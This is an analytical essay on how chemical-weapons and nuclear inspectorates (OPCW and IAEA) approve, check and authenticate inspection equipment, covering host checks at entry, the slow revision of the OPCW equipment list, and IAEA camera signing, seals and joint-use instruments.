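The check at the point of entry works the same way for any instrument, including a GC-MS. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for firms that face inspection, describes the practice at British airports. The team's equipment arrives in sealed holdalls. A technical adviser from the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down breaks the seals and, with a member of the team, checks the contents against the inspection mandate and the list of approved equipment for that inspection. They may then reseal the equipment for the journey to the plant.

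Under the OPCW's 1997 procedure, the authentication documents must describe the instrument, its technical specifications and its operational requirements. They must also explain how the Secretariat designated, calibrated and approved it. That explanation matters because the host may repeat those steps itself. For a GC-MS, one test in the 2010 specifications is to inject 50 billionths of a gram of malathion, an insecticide chemically related to nerve agents. The resulting signal must be at least ten times as strong as the background noise.

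The host may then examine the instrument by eye and test it in other ways that do not damage it. The host chooses the method but must take account of any suggestions from the inspection team leader. Team members stay with the equipment throughout. If the team leader thinks a test could break the instrument or interfere with how it works, the leader must tell the host's representative, and the procedure forbids any test that would do so. But nobody at the airport has the authority to settle a disagreement over whether a test would do so.

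The host may inspect the software as well as the hardware, as long as it doesn't alter stored data the instrument needs to work. To check the blinding, it could inject a mixture of harmless compounds and one scheduled chemical, then see whether the screen shows only the scheduled chemical. The 1997 procedure doesn't prescribe this test but seems to allow it. The host could also compare the installed program with the verified original, for example by computing a hash of each.

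The host has limited time to do this. The annex obliges it to help the team reach the site within 12 hours of arrival, and the border check must not interfere with the Convention's deadlines. Under the 2010 specifications, a GC-MS may take up to three hours to set up and another two to pack. If the host wants to see it working, that could leave only seven hours for the test itself, the remaining equipment, the paperwork and the journey. Most hosts probably settle for less. The UK guide's account of the airport checks mentions comparing equipment with lists but does not mention testing software.

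Comparing the software with the original proves that the instrument carries the program the Secretariat approved, but not that this program is harmless, and an afternoon at an airport is too short to find that out. The 2010 edition therefore includes a right to *familiarisation*. Each state's national authority should have access to every item on the list, and to how inspectors will use it, in good time before its first use on that state's territory. A state denied this access may refuse to let inspectors use the item there. Paragraph 29 of the annex does not include this ground for refusal. The provision was still in use in November 2025, when the OPCW's *Information for National Authorities of States Parties on Approved Inspection Equipment* (2025) drew states' attention to it.

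If the GC-MS fails the check, the host may exclude it. The instrument then stays at the point of entry under joint control or joint seal, so neither side can tamper with it alone, and the team collects it on the way out. The inspection continues without it. Inspectors can still rely on samples and records, or ask to borrow an instrument at the plant, though borrowing one raises doubts.

The inspection report must list every exclusion and the reasons the host gave. It must also mention any discussion of how to carry out the check or how far it should go, and any other incident during the check. This record comes too late to help the inspection in progress, but the Secretariat will have it, and it is the main restraint on a host that excludes equipment in bad faith.

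The procedure also applies on departure, when the host may show that someone modified the instrument or used it for purposes outside the inspection's needs. If the host's representative and the team leader cannot resolve the matter, the instrument stays at the point of exit under joint control or seal until the two sides settle the dispute with a representative of the Secretariat present.

### Using the instrument, and clearing its memory

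The OPCW's *The Use of Approved Equipment During On-Site Inspections* (1997) limits how inspectors can use an instrument even after it has cleared the airport. Its use is subject to the rules on confidentiality and safety and to any agreement for the particular facility. Under the 2010 edition of the list, a host that restricts equipment for safety reasons should consult with the inspectors on an alternative procedure that still achieves the goals of the inspection. The confidentiality provision does not call for this consultation, though the host must still demonstrate its compliance.

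Restrictions on equipment are greatest in a challenge inspection, which one member state can request at any site in another, declared or not. Around the perimeter, inspectors may use approved equipment under roughly the ordinary rules. Inside, where the host may control access to protect sensitive areas, the two sides negotiate which types of equipment the team may use, "if any", and where, how and for how long. The Conference's approval of a device therefore does not guarantee that inspectors can use it inside the site, even though this is the type of inspection where suspicion is greatest. According to the UK government, no state has yet requested a challenge inspection, so how these rules would work in practice is unknown.

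The OPCW's *Measures in Relation to Approved Equipment Following Completion of Inspection Activities* (1997) treats data left on equipment in much the same way as chemical contamination. If the host's representative has reason to believe that the equipment holds information unrelated to the inspection, the representative can ask the team leader to remove it. If that fails, the two sides may send the equipment under joint seal to the OPCW, where someone from the host state can watch the staff erase the information. In exceptional cases, the host may keep a detachable part, such as a disk, and give the team an identical one. The host may keep the whole instrument only in "very exceptional cases", and must then replace it, or pay the full replacement cost within seven days of the team's departure.

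If the GC-MS does not detect the chemicals the inspectors were looking for, the sample, the computer file and any printouts count as irrelevant to the inspection, and the team may not keep the data. This protects an innocent plant well, but it also means that nobody can search the file again years later, when chemists know about a new agent. The rule does not affect the team's right to send a sample to a laboratory elsewhere, or a state's rights in a challenge inspection.

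The host receives an identical copy of everything the team records and takes away, so it can see all the data leaving the plant. Operators of plants with IAEA cameras often cannot. The exception is the OPCW's own software and reference data, if the Secretariat has sealed and certified them on a medium that cannot record anything new. The host may inspect that software at the airport, but these rules give it no right to keep a copy for its experts to analyse.

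## Keeping the OPCW list up to date, 1998 to 2026

Inspectors noticed gaps in the May 1997 equipment list within about a year. It included no wet-weather clothing, for example, and nothing to keep the sun off their heads. Adding a missing item requires a decision by all OPCW member states in the Conference, and changing the specifications of a listed item requires the approval of the Executive Council. The Secretariat can start using a new model that fits the existing specifications just by giving notice.

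| Change | Who decides | Basis | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new type of equipment | Conference, on the Council's recommendation | Part II, paragraph 27 of the annex, and a procedure of 2002 | 14 months for a temperature logger, 12 years for duct tape |
| New specifications for a listed type | Executive Council | Conference decision of 2003 | 60 days for comments, then a Council session |
| A new model of a listed type | Technical Secretariat | The listed specifications, and each state's right to examine equipment beforehand | Usually 30 days |

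The procedures for new types and new specifications did not exist in 1998. States drew them up after the Secretariat's first attempt to add to the list stalled.

### The proposals of October 1998

On 8 October 1998, the Director-General sent the Conference a proposal for 19 new items and changes to some existing entries. A task force from several parts of the Secretariat had prepared it, and the OPCW gave reasons for each item. Most of the items were modest. Inspectors wanted duct tape to seal the gap between their gloves and protective suits, where a chemical agent could get in. They also asked for a head-worn miner's lamp to keep both hands free. A compressor would let them refill breathing-air cylinders on site instead of transporting full ones, which had to travel as dangerous goods.

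Four of the items were for monitoring sites rather than equipping inspectors. The Secretariat hoped they would make verification cheaper, particularly at plants where states destroy their chemical weapons. One was a closed-circuit television system with motion detectors, a time-lapse recorder, at least eight hours of battery power and storage for about a month of recordings. It had to be completely separate from the host's cameras. It had no link to The Hague, so staff would have watched the pictures at the plant.

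The proposed tracking device did have such a link. It would have reported its position to within 25 metres, and could have carried sensors for movement, vibration or an opening door. It would have sent its encrypted log either to a nearby collection point or by satellite to OPCW headquarters. The other two items were a monitor strapped to the outside of a pipe to record when the flow started and stopped, and software to build a three-dimensional model of a plant from photographs and flag any changes since the last inspection.

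By the IAEA's standards, the camera system was poorly protected. The cameras would have stood in the host's building day and night, but the system's specifications don't mention signed pictures or tamper-indicating housings. They cover joysticks, heaters and weatherproof housings. The general requirements for all equipment might have partly made up for this. The tracker's specifications were better, since they required the device to detect attempts to tamper with it.

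### A dispute about procedure

The Conference met in November 1998 but could not reach a decision on the equipment proposals. They were one of nine matters that it sent back to the Council, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Executive Council on the Performance of Its Activities* (1999). In December the Secretariat consulted technical experts from member states and also supplied a detailed justification, a technical description and an estimated price for the new items. After further talks in March 1999, the Director-General submitted a list again on 8 April.

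Later that month, China, Cuba, India, Iran and Pakistan submitted a proposal to the Council, arguing that the OPCW needed procedures for procuring inspection equipment and revising specifications. The Council considered a draft decision on this and deferred it to its next meeting. The Council's report records no objection to any particular item, so it is unclear whether any state had concerns about equipment such as the cameras and trackers. The five states may have asked for procedures to avoid objecting to specific items openly, or they may simply have wanted the rules settled before the purchases.

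The proposals came before the Conference again that summer. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (1999) shows that the Conference passed them to its Committee of the Whole, a working body open to all members, which Iran's ambassador chaired. They went back to the Council once more. Yet at the same session states adopted a procedure for certifying the databases that inspectors use on site to identify chemicals, so they could agree even on sensitive technical matters.

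Five states could not have defeated the list in a vote. With 102 member states at the 1999 session, blocking a two-thirds majority would have taken 35 votes if every state had voted. But the OPCW prefers consensus, and sun hats would have seemed too minor an issue to force a vote over. A small group can therefore delay an item for years without having to say what is wrong with it.

The OPCW's *Report of the Executive Council on the Performance of Its Activities* (2000) mentions a discussion of the Council's need to move away from "excessive involvement in administrative detail". According to the report, the Council's chairman circulated a new draft decision on the equipment in February 2000, and the Council decided to continue its consultations.

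### The procedures of 2002 and 2003

In October 2002, states agreed on a procedure for adding new types of equipment to the list. The matching procedure for specifications took longer. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Committee of the Whole* (2002), delegates had accepted two of the procedure's three operative paragraphs but could not agree on wording for the last. They agreed on the principles behind it: states should be able to review and comment on proposed specifications, and the Council should keep the role the Convention gives it. The Council approved a version of the procedure for provisional use that December.

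The Conference made this version permanent in October 2003, four and a half years after the five states had raised the issue. Under the OPCW's *Procedures for Revising the Technical Specifications for Approved Equipment* (2003), the Director-General drafts the new specifications, explains their technical benefits and sends them to all member states. The Director-General considers any comments that arrive within 60 days, then submits the specifications and the results of the review to the Council. The Council approves the specifications item by item, so a dispute over one item does not have to delay the others. Any item the Council does not approve goes to informal consultations.

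The decision also gives some idea of what states had been worried about. It requires equipment that meets the specifications to be commercially available to the Convention's members. A host state can then buy the same model and take it apart in its own laboratory instead of relying on a demonstration by the Secretariat. This may have mattered particularly to states that face export controls, though that reason is not in the decision. The decision also reaffirms that procurement is open to all member states, and it discourages the OPCW from discarding equipment that still works unless newer technology makes inspections more cost-effective.

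The first new type of equipment to go through the system was a temperature logger, a small device that records the temperature around medical kits and sample containers. Heat can spoil the drugs in a kit and invalidate the analysis of a sample. Without a temperature record, staff had been throwing away medicines that might still have been good. The OPCW's *Item Recommended for Inclusion on the List of Approved Equipment* (2004) sets out the case in detail, including the alternatives staff had rejected, such as insulating the kits, which would have made them heavier and more expensive to transport.

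The Director-General recommended the logger on 10 October 2003. Member states could comment, and none sent negative comments. The Council endorsed it on 23 March 2004, and the Conference approved it on 30 November. The process took 417 days, although the Secretariat wanted only ten loggers, priced at 200 euros each. More than half of that time, 252 days, passed between the Council's endorsement and the Conference's approval. Because the Conference holds annual sessions, even an item that nobody opposes can easily take that long.

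### The Council changes specifications

On the day it endorsed the logger, the Council also approved changes to the kit for collecting samples. These changes did not have to wait for the Conference. The OPCW's 2010 list cites further Council decisions on specifications in November 2006, June 2007, June 2008 and October 2008, bringing the total to five in under five years. Several of the decisions concern the GC-MS and the kits used to collect or prepare samples for it, and one covers the gloves that inspectors wear around chemical weapons.

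The decision of October 2008 allowed digital photography in place of instant film. The Secretariat had asked for this in October 1998, because inspectors in a contaminated area could seal a digital camera in a protective bag and print the pictures afterwards. An instant camera was difficult to bag, so both the camera and its photographs became contaminated. A conventional film camera could go in a protective cover, but somebody then had to develop the film, which added expense and a risk to confidentiality.

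A digital camera is harder for the host to check, though, because it might keep a copy of a picture, whereas a Polaroid camera produces a print that everyone can look at. The new specifications therefore require the camera to store its files on a removable medium and to retain no data once that medium is removed, so that the host knows where all the pictures are. They also set a minimum resolution of five megapixels, so that the inspectorate gets pictures it can use.

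This shows a weakness in leaving specifications to the Council. A rule that no data may stay in the camera is one of the host's main protections, but the Council can change it, and most member states do not sit on the Council at any given time. Those states can comment during the 60 days but have no vote. However, the Director-General must report the results of the review to the Council, and a specification must still comply with the operational requirements, which the 2003 procedure does not authorise the Council to change. The compromise seems reasonable, given that the OPCW took ten years to accept a digital camera.

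### The revision of 2010

In April 2008 a special session of the Conference, which reviewed how the Convention was working, asked the Secretariat to go through the whole list and seek advice from the Scientific Advisory Board. It also called for a list that the OPCW could adjust "promptly as items become obsolete". The Board discussed the update at two sessions. The 2010 decision lists the dates of the later steps.

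| Step | Date | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Review session's report requests the revision | 18 April 2008 | |
| Secretariat sends its proposal to the Council | 29 March 2010 | 710 |
| Secretariat issues corrections based on states' comments | 17 September 2010 | 172 |
| Council recommends the list | 6 October 2010 | 19 |
| Conference adopts it | 30 November 2010 | 55 |

The process took 956 days, and about three quarters of that passed before the Secretariat put its proposal to the Council. In 1998, by contrast, a proposal was ready after about a year of inspections, but states could not decide on it. The long preparation may have made the decision easier, because the Board had already examined the technical questions and the Secretariat had included the states' amendments in the text.

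The Conference adopted four of the 19 items from 1998: the compressor, the sun hat, the duct tape and the miner's lamp. According to notes beside them, the Secretariat had submitted them in April 1999 and they were "never approved". Inspectors still needed approval to use duct tape on their suits 12 years after the first request, according to the note on that item. States were probably not responsible for all of this delay, because the Secretariat could presumably have used the 2002 procedure for duct tape, as it had for the temperature logger.

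The other 15 items do not appear on the 2010 list by name. All four kinds of monitoring equipment are missing, as are:

- the wet-weather clothing, mask hood, powered air filter, wide-area agent monitor and "banana oil", a strong-smelling liquid for testing whether a mask fits
- the bar code reader and the general-purpose thermometer
- the mobile telephone, acoustic coupler, and repeater and base stations for short-range radios

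Some of these needs were met in other ways. The list already included a kit for testing masks, and a hand-held satellite telephone was added in 2010 for inspectors in remote areas. The decision does not explain what happened to the rest, and the Secretariat may have dropped some of them itself.

The list had no type for installed cameras or sensors, so continuous monitoring needed separate authorisation. In July 2014 the Executive Council authorised remote monitoring in Syria. A decision about one country can be tailored to its sites and to how far other states trust it, without requiring every member to accept the same equipment on its own territory. But monitoring another country would need a new decision.

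The column in the 2010 list that gives reasons for changes since 1997 is incomplete. It is blank for notebook computers, although their entry specifies 80 gigabytes of storage and USB 2.0 ports, which nobody would have required in 1997. A blank therefore does not prove that an entry, such as the one for the satellite positioning receiver, kept its original wording.

### Thirty days' notice

While proposals for new types of equipment and changes to specifications were stalled, the Secretariat kept buying new models that met the existing specifications for types it already had. The OPCW's consolidated list of March 2020 cites 47 notices of new equipment between July 1998 and October 2019, or slightly more than two a year. Twenty of these notices date from between the proposals of October 1998 and the adoption of the new list in 2010.

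The notices are based on the right to familiarisation described earlier. The 2010 decision sets no fixed period for familiarisation, but in practice the Secretariat allows 30 days. The OPCW's *Invitation to National Authorities of States Parties to Familiarise Themselves* (2008) shows that it already did so before the revision, and the OPCW's 2021 and 2023 invitations use almost the same words.

For each model, the 2020 list gives the date on which it became "legally deployable". A Garmin positioning receiver in a notice of 10 December 2008, for instance, became deployable 30 days later, on 9 January 2009. The period is not always exactly 30 days, and for several cameras notified on 19 February 2014 it was only 27. For the original equipment, the list gives 29 April 1997, the day the Convention entered into force. That date is probably just a bookkeeping convention, because the Conference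 did not adopt the original list until 24 days later, and the information package that the 2020 list cites for this equipment dates from July 1999.

The Secretariat does not need states to answer its notices. It announces that it intends to start using the items after 30 days and invites national authorities to contact it if they want to see them. A state can refuse to allow an item on its territory if the OPCW has denied it access to that item, but the decision does not give this right to a state that never asked for access. Thirty days is a short time for a small ministry to notice the invitation, find an expert and arrange a visit. A state that misses the deadline can still ask later, because the rule concerns first use on its own territory and an inspection there may be years away.

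The notices also name the supplier, and anyone can buy much of the equipment. The 2020 list includes GoPro cameras, an iPad Mini and a Samsung tablet. A host worried about the iPad could buy one and examine it. But the Secretariat's iPad may run different software, and the OPCW's *Invitation to National Authorities of States Parties to Familiarise Themselves* (2026) does not give software versions. An update can give a tablet new functions without changing its model name, so a host that examined one last year may not know what it can do now.

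The Secretariat publishes consolidated lists of the equipment it has bought, so that states don't have to search through dozens of notices. These include the OPCW's *Information for Familiarisation Purposes for National Authorities of States Parties* (2016) and the 2020 list that replaced it. The 2020 list marks some items as no longer in use, including the Polaroid cameras. Others seem to have stayed in use, since the list still shows the original binoculars and compass without marking them as retired.

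### How far a category can stretch

The Secretariat first decides whether a new product belongs under an existing heading. Often the decision hardly matters, and nobody is likely to object to the following examples from the notice of April 2026. It puts a 95-litre trolley bag under "shoulder bag" and a head torch certified for explosive atmospheres under "miner's lamp". It also includes a magnifying glass with a magnification of five, although the specifications call for more than five.

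Other cases are less trivial. In 2014 the Secretariat notified a thermal camera under "night-vision scope". The specifications describe a scope that works passively, using starlight or other surrounding light. A thermal camera is also passive, but it detects heat, so it may show which pipes are hot or how full a tank is. A plant manager who would accept a night-vision scope might object to a thermal camera. In 2018 the Secretariat placed a unit from LiveU, a maker of live-video transmission equipment, under "instant camera". An instant camera produces a print that the host can inspect before the team leaves, but live video leaves the site as soon as the team sends it.

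The strangest case is the Apple AirTag, which the April 2026 notice lists as "GPS tracking equipment" under the heading for satellite positioning receivers, with the Dutch electronics retailer Coolblue as the supplier. An AirTag has no satellite receiver. It broadcasts a short-range radio signal, and nearby Apple devices that detect it report it, along with their own location, through Apple's network. The owner then sees the tag's approximate position on a phone.

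This is hard to reconcile with the entry in the 2010 list, under which a receiver must display its own position and must not be able to emit signals or connect to other equipment. An AirTag has no display and works only by emitting signals to other equipment. The notice nevertheless states that the new items conform to the approved specifications, and it has "N/A" in the column for approved changes to those specifications. The Secretariat evidently did not rely on a Council decision to relax the entry.

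The tags may be only for finding cases that an airline has lost, which is the obvious use and a harmless one, though the notice doesn't give their purpose. A tag in a suitcase at an airport gives the OPCW no information about a chemical plant, and inside a plant that bans mobile phones, it might not report anything at all. But the notice doesn't limit the tags to luggage. A tag left in an equipment case could report the team's movements over a private company's network, and that company isn't bound by the Convention's confidentiality rules in the way the Secretariat is.

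Member states had already seen a proposal for a tracking device in 1998. That device was more capable than the consumer tracker added to the list 27 years later on 30 days' notice, and it had a different purpose, which was to monitor items and locations that matter under the Convention. It did come with specifications that states could discuss, including encryption and tamper detection, but it was never added to the list.

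A host that doesn't want the AirTag on site can exclude it at the point of entry without showing that it is dangerous, because the tag plainly does not match the text of the approved description. Losing the tag would hardly affect the inspection, so this case will probably never cause a serious dispute.

The same flexible reading could do more damage with a more powerful device. Hosts accept the list in advance because they can see from each entry roughly what a device can learn and send. If the Secretariat stretches an entry to cover a different way of sensing or transmitting, hosts can no longer rely on the Conference's approval for that information. But judging by the duct tape, a strict reading would have kept some useful tools from inspectors for years. As a middle course, the Secretariat could use the 2003 procedure to ask the Council to rewrite the entry and give every state 60 days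 to comment. That would suit a better receiver with a new kind of display, but a tracker that depends on strangers' phones looks more like a new type of device, which should go to the Conference.

### A device can fit its category and still be unsafe

In August 2015 the OPCW notified its members of encryption devices made by Crypto AG, a Swiss company. Inspectors need to communicate privately with headquarters in The Hague, and the list has long included secure telephones. In February 2020, The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG in 1970. According to their account, the two agencies rigged equipment that the company sold to foreign governments in order to read those governments' messages, and the CIA remained the owner until 2018.

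If that account is right, the CIA owned the company when the OPCW issued its notice. The reporting did not show that the OPCW's units were compromised, and the company could have sold sound devices to some customers and weakened ones to others. But the OPCW's procedures would probably not have revealed a weakness. At the airport, the host checks whether an item matches its description and carries the right documents, and a device weakened at the factory would pass. Familiarisation would help only a state whose experts could find a flaw that many of Crypto AG's government customers had missed for decades.

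The specifications would not have helped much either. The 2010 entry for satellite telephone terminals describes the secure telephone used with them as "any commercial/export model". It sets no standard for the encryption and does not require anyone to disclose who designed it or who owns the manufacturer.

The threat in this case comes from a third state, which might learn the host's trade secrets and the inspectors' suspicions if it could read the team's messages. But the host's right to examine equipment was designed to protect the host from the inspectors, and the Secretariat's seals and certificates protect the device from tampering after purchase. To find a weakness built in at the factory, somebody with enough time and skill to attack the design has to study it.

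## The IAEA authenticates digital instruments and tests them for weaknesses, 1990s to 2026

Before the IAEA uses a new kind of instrument in inspections, specialists must look for ways someone could falsify its data. Tolk and colleagues described this rule in 2008. Either the agency's own experts carry out a *vulnerability review*, or an outside party carries out a *vulnerability assessment*. Both assume that the attacker is the plant's operator, supported by the host state. The need for such studies grew in the 1990s, when the agency began replacing film and videotape with digital instruments. These run software, work for months without an inspector, and often send their data through equipment that the host can access.

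### From film to digital files

According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), the agency moved from film to videotape and then to digital cameras largely because the commercial market did. Digital cameras also have fewer moving parts, so they break down less often, and they improve security because the agency can sign and encrypt their pictures.

In the late 1990s, the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that the IAEA was testing three digital systems in the field, one each from France, Germany and the United States. The agency had no research and development resources of its own, so it relied on national support programmes, through which member states develop equipment for it. Some of the states the agency inspects therefore help to design its instruments.

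The agency's standard cameras came to use a digital module called DCM 14, which digitises, compresses, signs and encrypts each picture and keeps a copy. The agency had looked repeatedly for a suitable commercial camera, but even the closest candidates would have needed expensive changes. By 2011 it had about 1,000 cameras at 170 sites. A later issue of the IAEA Bulletin reported over 1,400 cameras, along with 400 radiation detectors and other sensors.

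Radiation detectors changed in the same way. At Candu reactors, which can be refuelled while running, one set of detectors registers the fuel bundles leaving the core and another counts them on their way to the storage pond. The recording module can run on batteries for at least three months.

The IAEA then began to receive data directly in Vienna. An early system in Switzerland transmitted pictures from two cameras and data from two electronic seals by satellite. Remote transmission reduces the need for inspection visits, which cost both sides money, but it gives the host more opportunities to interfere. Tolk and colleagues mention at least one installation where the data cross the host country's network and are stored on its computers.

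### One picture, from sensor to reviewer

The IAEA wants a camera above a power station's spent fuel pond to take at least two pictures of any item that moves, because two pictures show its direction. If the fastest way of removing a fuel assembly takes ten minutes, the camera must take a picture at least every five minutes, or at least 288 a day. According to the IAEA, one of its cameras can store up to 150,000 pictures on a two-gigabyte card, enough for about 17 months at this rate.

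The camera signs each picture before it leaves the housing. The signed data include the time or a counter, so that nobody can pass off an old picture as a new one. The agency needs either a trusted clock in the equipment or a trusted time-stamping service to date the pictures. The camera also encrypts the picture, with a key long enough to keep it secret for as long as needed. The agency follows the recommendations of standards bodies, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, when choosing the key length.

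All of this depends on the private key staying inside a *tamper-indicating enclosure*. Its walls might be made of a brittle material that is hard to repair, or contain optical fibres that stop carrying light if cut. Tolk and colleagues would put the stored keys, the sensors, any cable carrying raw signals and any cabinet handling unsigned data inside such enclosures. A locked cabinet isn't enough unless the agency has certified it for this purpose. The rule also applies during shipping, storage and installation, whenever an unauthorised person might reach the equipment.

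Inspectors then have to examine the enclosures, which are often in awkward places. The plant has to provide an escort and sometimes scaffolding. Engineers therefore try to make the protected area small by signing the data close to the sensor. In the *next generation surveillance system* (NGSS), the camera that succeeded the DCM 14, a sealed core protects both the critical electronics and the optical sensor. According to the IAEA Bulletin, the system has three layers of cryptographic protection and uses both passive and active tamper indication.

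Passive protection leaves a mark that an inspector has to find, whereas active protection detects an intrusion and reports it. Tolk and colleagues suggest that with good enough active protection, inspectors might need to examine the enclosure only when something looks wrong. That would save many visits, but the agency would lose a routine check by a person and depend on the device itself to report that someone had opened it.

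No enclosure protects the space in front of a camera's lens. In 2011 the IAEA was developing a laser range finder to attach to its DCM 14 cameras to defend against tampering there. Where nuclear material is hard to reach, the agency often covers each credible removal route with two devices, such as a camera and a seal, so that the same failure or trick could not defeat both.

Besides its pictures, the camera sends reports on its own condition, such as battery charge and signs of tampering. Technicians review these reports daily if the system transmits remotely, although the review may come up to three working days late. Otherwise, they may have to wait until the next visit. A failing battery can make a camera easier to attack, so the agency may keep such a report secret until someone repairs the fault.

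Technicians in Vienna can also change a sensor's settings, run tests and update its software remotely. If the operator has agreed to remote access, the agency may be able to install an upgrade without sending anyone. This is convenient for both sides, but the host then faces the same problem as with updates to the OPCW's tablets.

Under an IAEA policy paper, states have the right to know what kind of information the agency is transmitting and to have it appropriately encrypted. The agency uses a certified commercial product to create an encrypted link over the internet, and independent assessors concluded that it appeared to be properly configured at the sites they evaluated.

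Finally, an inspector reviews the pictures, typically weeks after the camera took them, and compares them with the operator's declarations. Operators can sign these declarations and send them by encrypted email, which makes it hard to deny later what they declared. The state and the agency choose a certificate authority (an organisation that vouches for the owners of keys) that they both trust for these emails. The host has no similar role in choosing whom to trust for the cameras.

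An honest operator also gains from good authentication. If the agency's data are unreliable, a system error or sabotage by somebody else can make a lawful plant look as if it is diverting material.

### Seals that keep a record

Inspectors send metal seals back to Vienna to be checked, so the agency may learn only months later that someone has opened one. Inspectors can check newer types on the spot. In 2009, according to the IAEA, staff verified 19,662 seals after removing them and another 8,532, about 30 per cent of the total, in place.

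One widely used electronic seal closes a loop of optical fibre and records when, and for how long, anyone opens it. The manufacturer embeds the electronics in a mixture of epoxy and ceramic particles that blocks X-rays, to make the seal harder to copy. An operator who needs to get into a container can now open and reattach the seal, guided by software and watched by a camera, without an inspector having to travel.

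Unlike a metal seal, the electronic seal lets the operator open the container, and the agency relies on the record to show what happened. The agency therefore has to trust the seal's clock and memory, and the camera, as well as the physical closure. Tolk and Zendel warn that when the operator shares the data, the operator knows as soon as a piece of equipment fails and might take advantage of it, which they consider especially serious for seals.

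### A monitor that reports only whether enrichment is low

Some instruments can reassure both sides by reporting very little. The IAEA's 2011 handbook describes one, the *continuous enrichment monitor*, which checks that a centrifuge plant is not producing highly enriched uranium. Uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent, and most power reactors use uranium enriched to a few per cent.

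The monitor sits on a pipe that carries uranium as a gas. One detector measures the 186-kiloelectronvolt gamma rays that come from uranium-235. This signal grows with the amount of uranium-235 in the pipe, which depends on both the enrichment and the amount of gas. The instrument therefore also sends X-rays through the pipe to find the gas pressure. Enrichment is proportional to the gamma signal divided by the pressure.

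Suppose that gas enriched to 4 per cent gives 1,000 counts a minute at normal pressure, and that no radiation comes from other sources. If the count rises to 1,500 while the pressure rises by half, the enrichment is still 4 per cent. If the pressure hasn't changed, the enrichment is 6 per cent. Highly enriched uranium would give at least 5,000 counts a minute at normal pressure.

The instrument does not send these numbers to Vienna. Twice a day it sends messages about its condition, with an alarm if it cannot confirm that the uranium is low-enriched or if it develops a fault. Like the OPCW's blinded chemical analyser, it measures more than it reports. The alarm is well designed, because a failed measurement triggers it instead of being taken as a sign that the plant is complying. But the agency cannot tell from the alarm alone whether the plant has broken the rules or a detector has failed.

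A later instrument, the *on-line enrichment monitor*, uses a shared system for sending data. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) lists both it and the NGSS camera as compatible with RAINSTORM, the IAEA's platform for collecting data from the field in real time. With a common platform, assessors can thoroughly study one method of signing and sending data instead of a different one for every instrument. But a weakness they miss could affect cameras, seals and enrichment monitors together.

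### When the operator owns the instrument

In a large automated plant, the operator often measures the same things as the agency. One plant that handles plutonium powder has 142 neutron detectors in fixed positions, which together show where the powder is and whether the amount has changed. The operator owns the detectors, and the inspectorate also uses their readings. Installing a second set would be expensive and would expose more workers to radiation. The 1972 model agreement also requires the agency to make full use of the state's own accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication.

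The agency cannot simply accept the readings, though. A policy paper on joint-use equipment took effect on 26 April 2006. According to Tolk and Zendel, the agency's Deputy Director General for Safeguards must approve each arrangement, which also needs a vulnerability analysis of the system as the parties will use it. This is in addition to the analysis done before the instrument was first authorised, because a detector that is secure in the agency's hands may not be secure when the suspected party owns it.

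After authenticating the equipment, the IAEA seals it, and the operator can access it only when an inspector is present. Agency staff install every upgrade and software patch and maintain all the parts that matter for security. The operator may have to wait for readings from its own instrument until it has declared how much material it holds, and it might never see some of them. Tolk and colleagues say that sharing an instrument may not be suitable if a plant needs the data immediately to run a process.

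Tolk and Zendel report that operators frustrated by this ask, "Why don't you trust us?" The reply is that the trust they want would often let them alter the equipment or the data, and the agency could then no longer call its conclusions independent. Only a directive from the Director General could authorise that degree of trust. An exception for trusted operators would require the agency to decide which states deserve it, and every other state would notice, though refusing one seems harsh towards an operator with a clean record.

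The agency can also use an operator's readings in less demanding ways. It can treat data from an instrument it does not trust as extra information and check whether they agree with its own data. If shared equipment falls short of a requirement, the parties can agree on compensating measures.

The inspectorate can also copy the signal from the operator's instrument and leave the instrument itself unchanged. Sandia's *enhanced data authentication system* sits on the line as close as possible to the operator's sensor, copies the data exactly, then signs and encrypts the copy for the inspectorate. According to Finch and colleagues, engineers have tested it at Springfields, a nuclear site in the United Kingdom. The operator can still use the instrument and gets its readings immediately. The weak point is the sensor, which the operator still controls.

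Finch and colleagues think the best place to start is a plant that packs spent fuel for permanent burial, such as the one Sweden has designed. There the operator's cranes and transporters could record the weight and movement of every fuel assembly and canister. These data are unlikely to be commercially sensitive, so the host has less reason to object. But the agency has more reason than usual to care about authenticity, because nobody will dig up a canister to measure it again, even if someone shows decades later that the signatures on the data were easy to forge.

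The IAEA can also share equipment with a third party. In the European Union, European Commission inspectors check nuclear material alongside the IAEA under the Euratom treaty. According to *Containment and Surveillance* (2021), the Commission may deal directly with plant operators, whereas the IAEA has to go through governments. Euratom developed some of the cameras the two inspectorates use jointly. A regional inspectorate has its own reasons to want genuine readings, but the IAEA's rules treat it as an outside party, so its equipment also needs a joint-use arrangement.

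### The gates before authorisation

A new instrument has to pass several stages before inspectors can use it. *Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, by Haddal, DeLand and colleagues, describes these stages as they stood in 2017.

| Stage | What the agency wants to know |
|---|---|
| Requirements | What does the instrument have to do? |
| Prototypes and field tests | Does it work in a real plant, and does the operator have concerns? |
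| Vulnerability review | Can independent experts find weaknesses? |
| Authorisation | Does it meet the users' requirements, with its security and reliability assessed, manuals written and training arranged? |
| Test of each system in Vienna | Does this particular unit work for a full inspection period? |

The first four stages amount to type approval, and the last is an item check. For an instrument that will work unattended, the final test typically lasts 90 days, the usual time between inspectors' visits. It reveals early component failures and configuration errors while the equipment is still easy to reach. But it is a reliability test, and Haddal and colleagues warn that testers may not look for malicious additions at this stage. They also warn that the owner could even come to trust a compromised system if it runs without problems for 90 days.

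In this account, operators give their views only during the field tests, and their only role is to raise concerns. The IAEA's authorisation therefore establishes whether the agency can trust an instrument. The host also needs to know what else the instrument might record, and this is left to negotiations over the individual plant.

The agency wrote these stages into an internal procedure, which had reached its ninth revision by 2004. In May 2015, the technical division of its Department of Safeguards issued a document on authorising equipment. Authorisation can take several years.

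The vulnerability review must be independent of the designers. If one country's support programme is developing an instrument, a different country's programme reviews it. A reviewer from another laboratory is more likely to question assumptions that the designers share. But the reviewers still work for programmes run by member states, so a host that suspects both states of hostility has little reason to accept their conclusion that a camera has no hidden functions.

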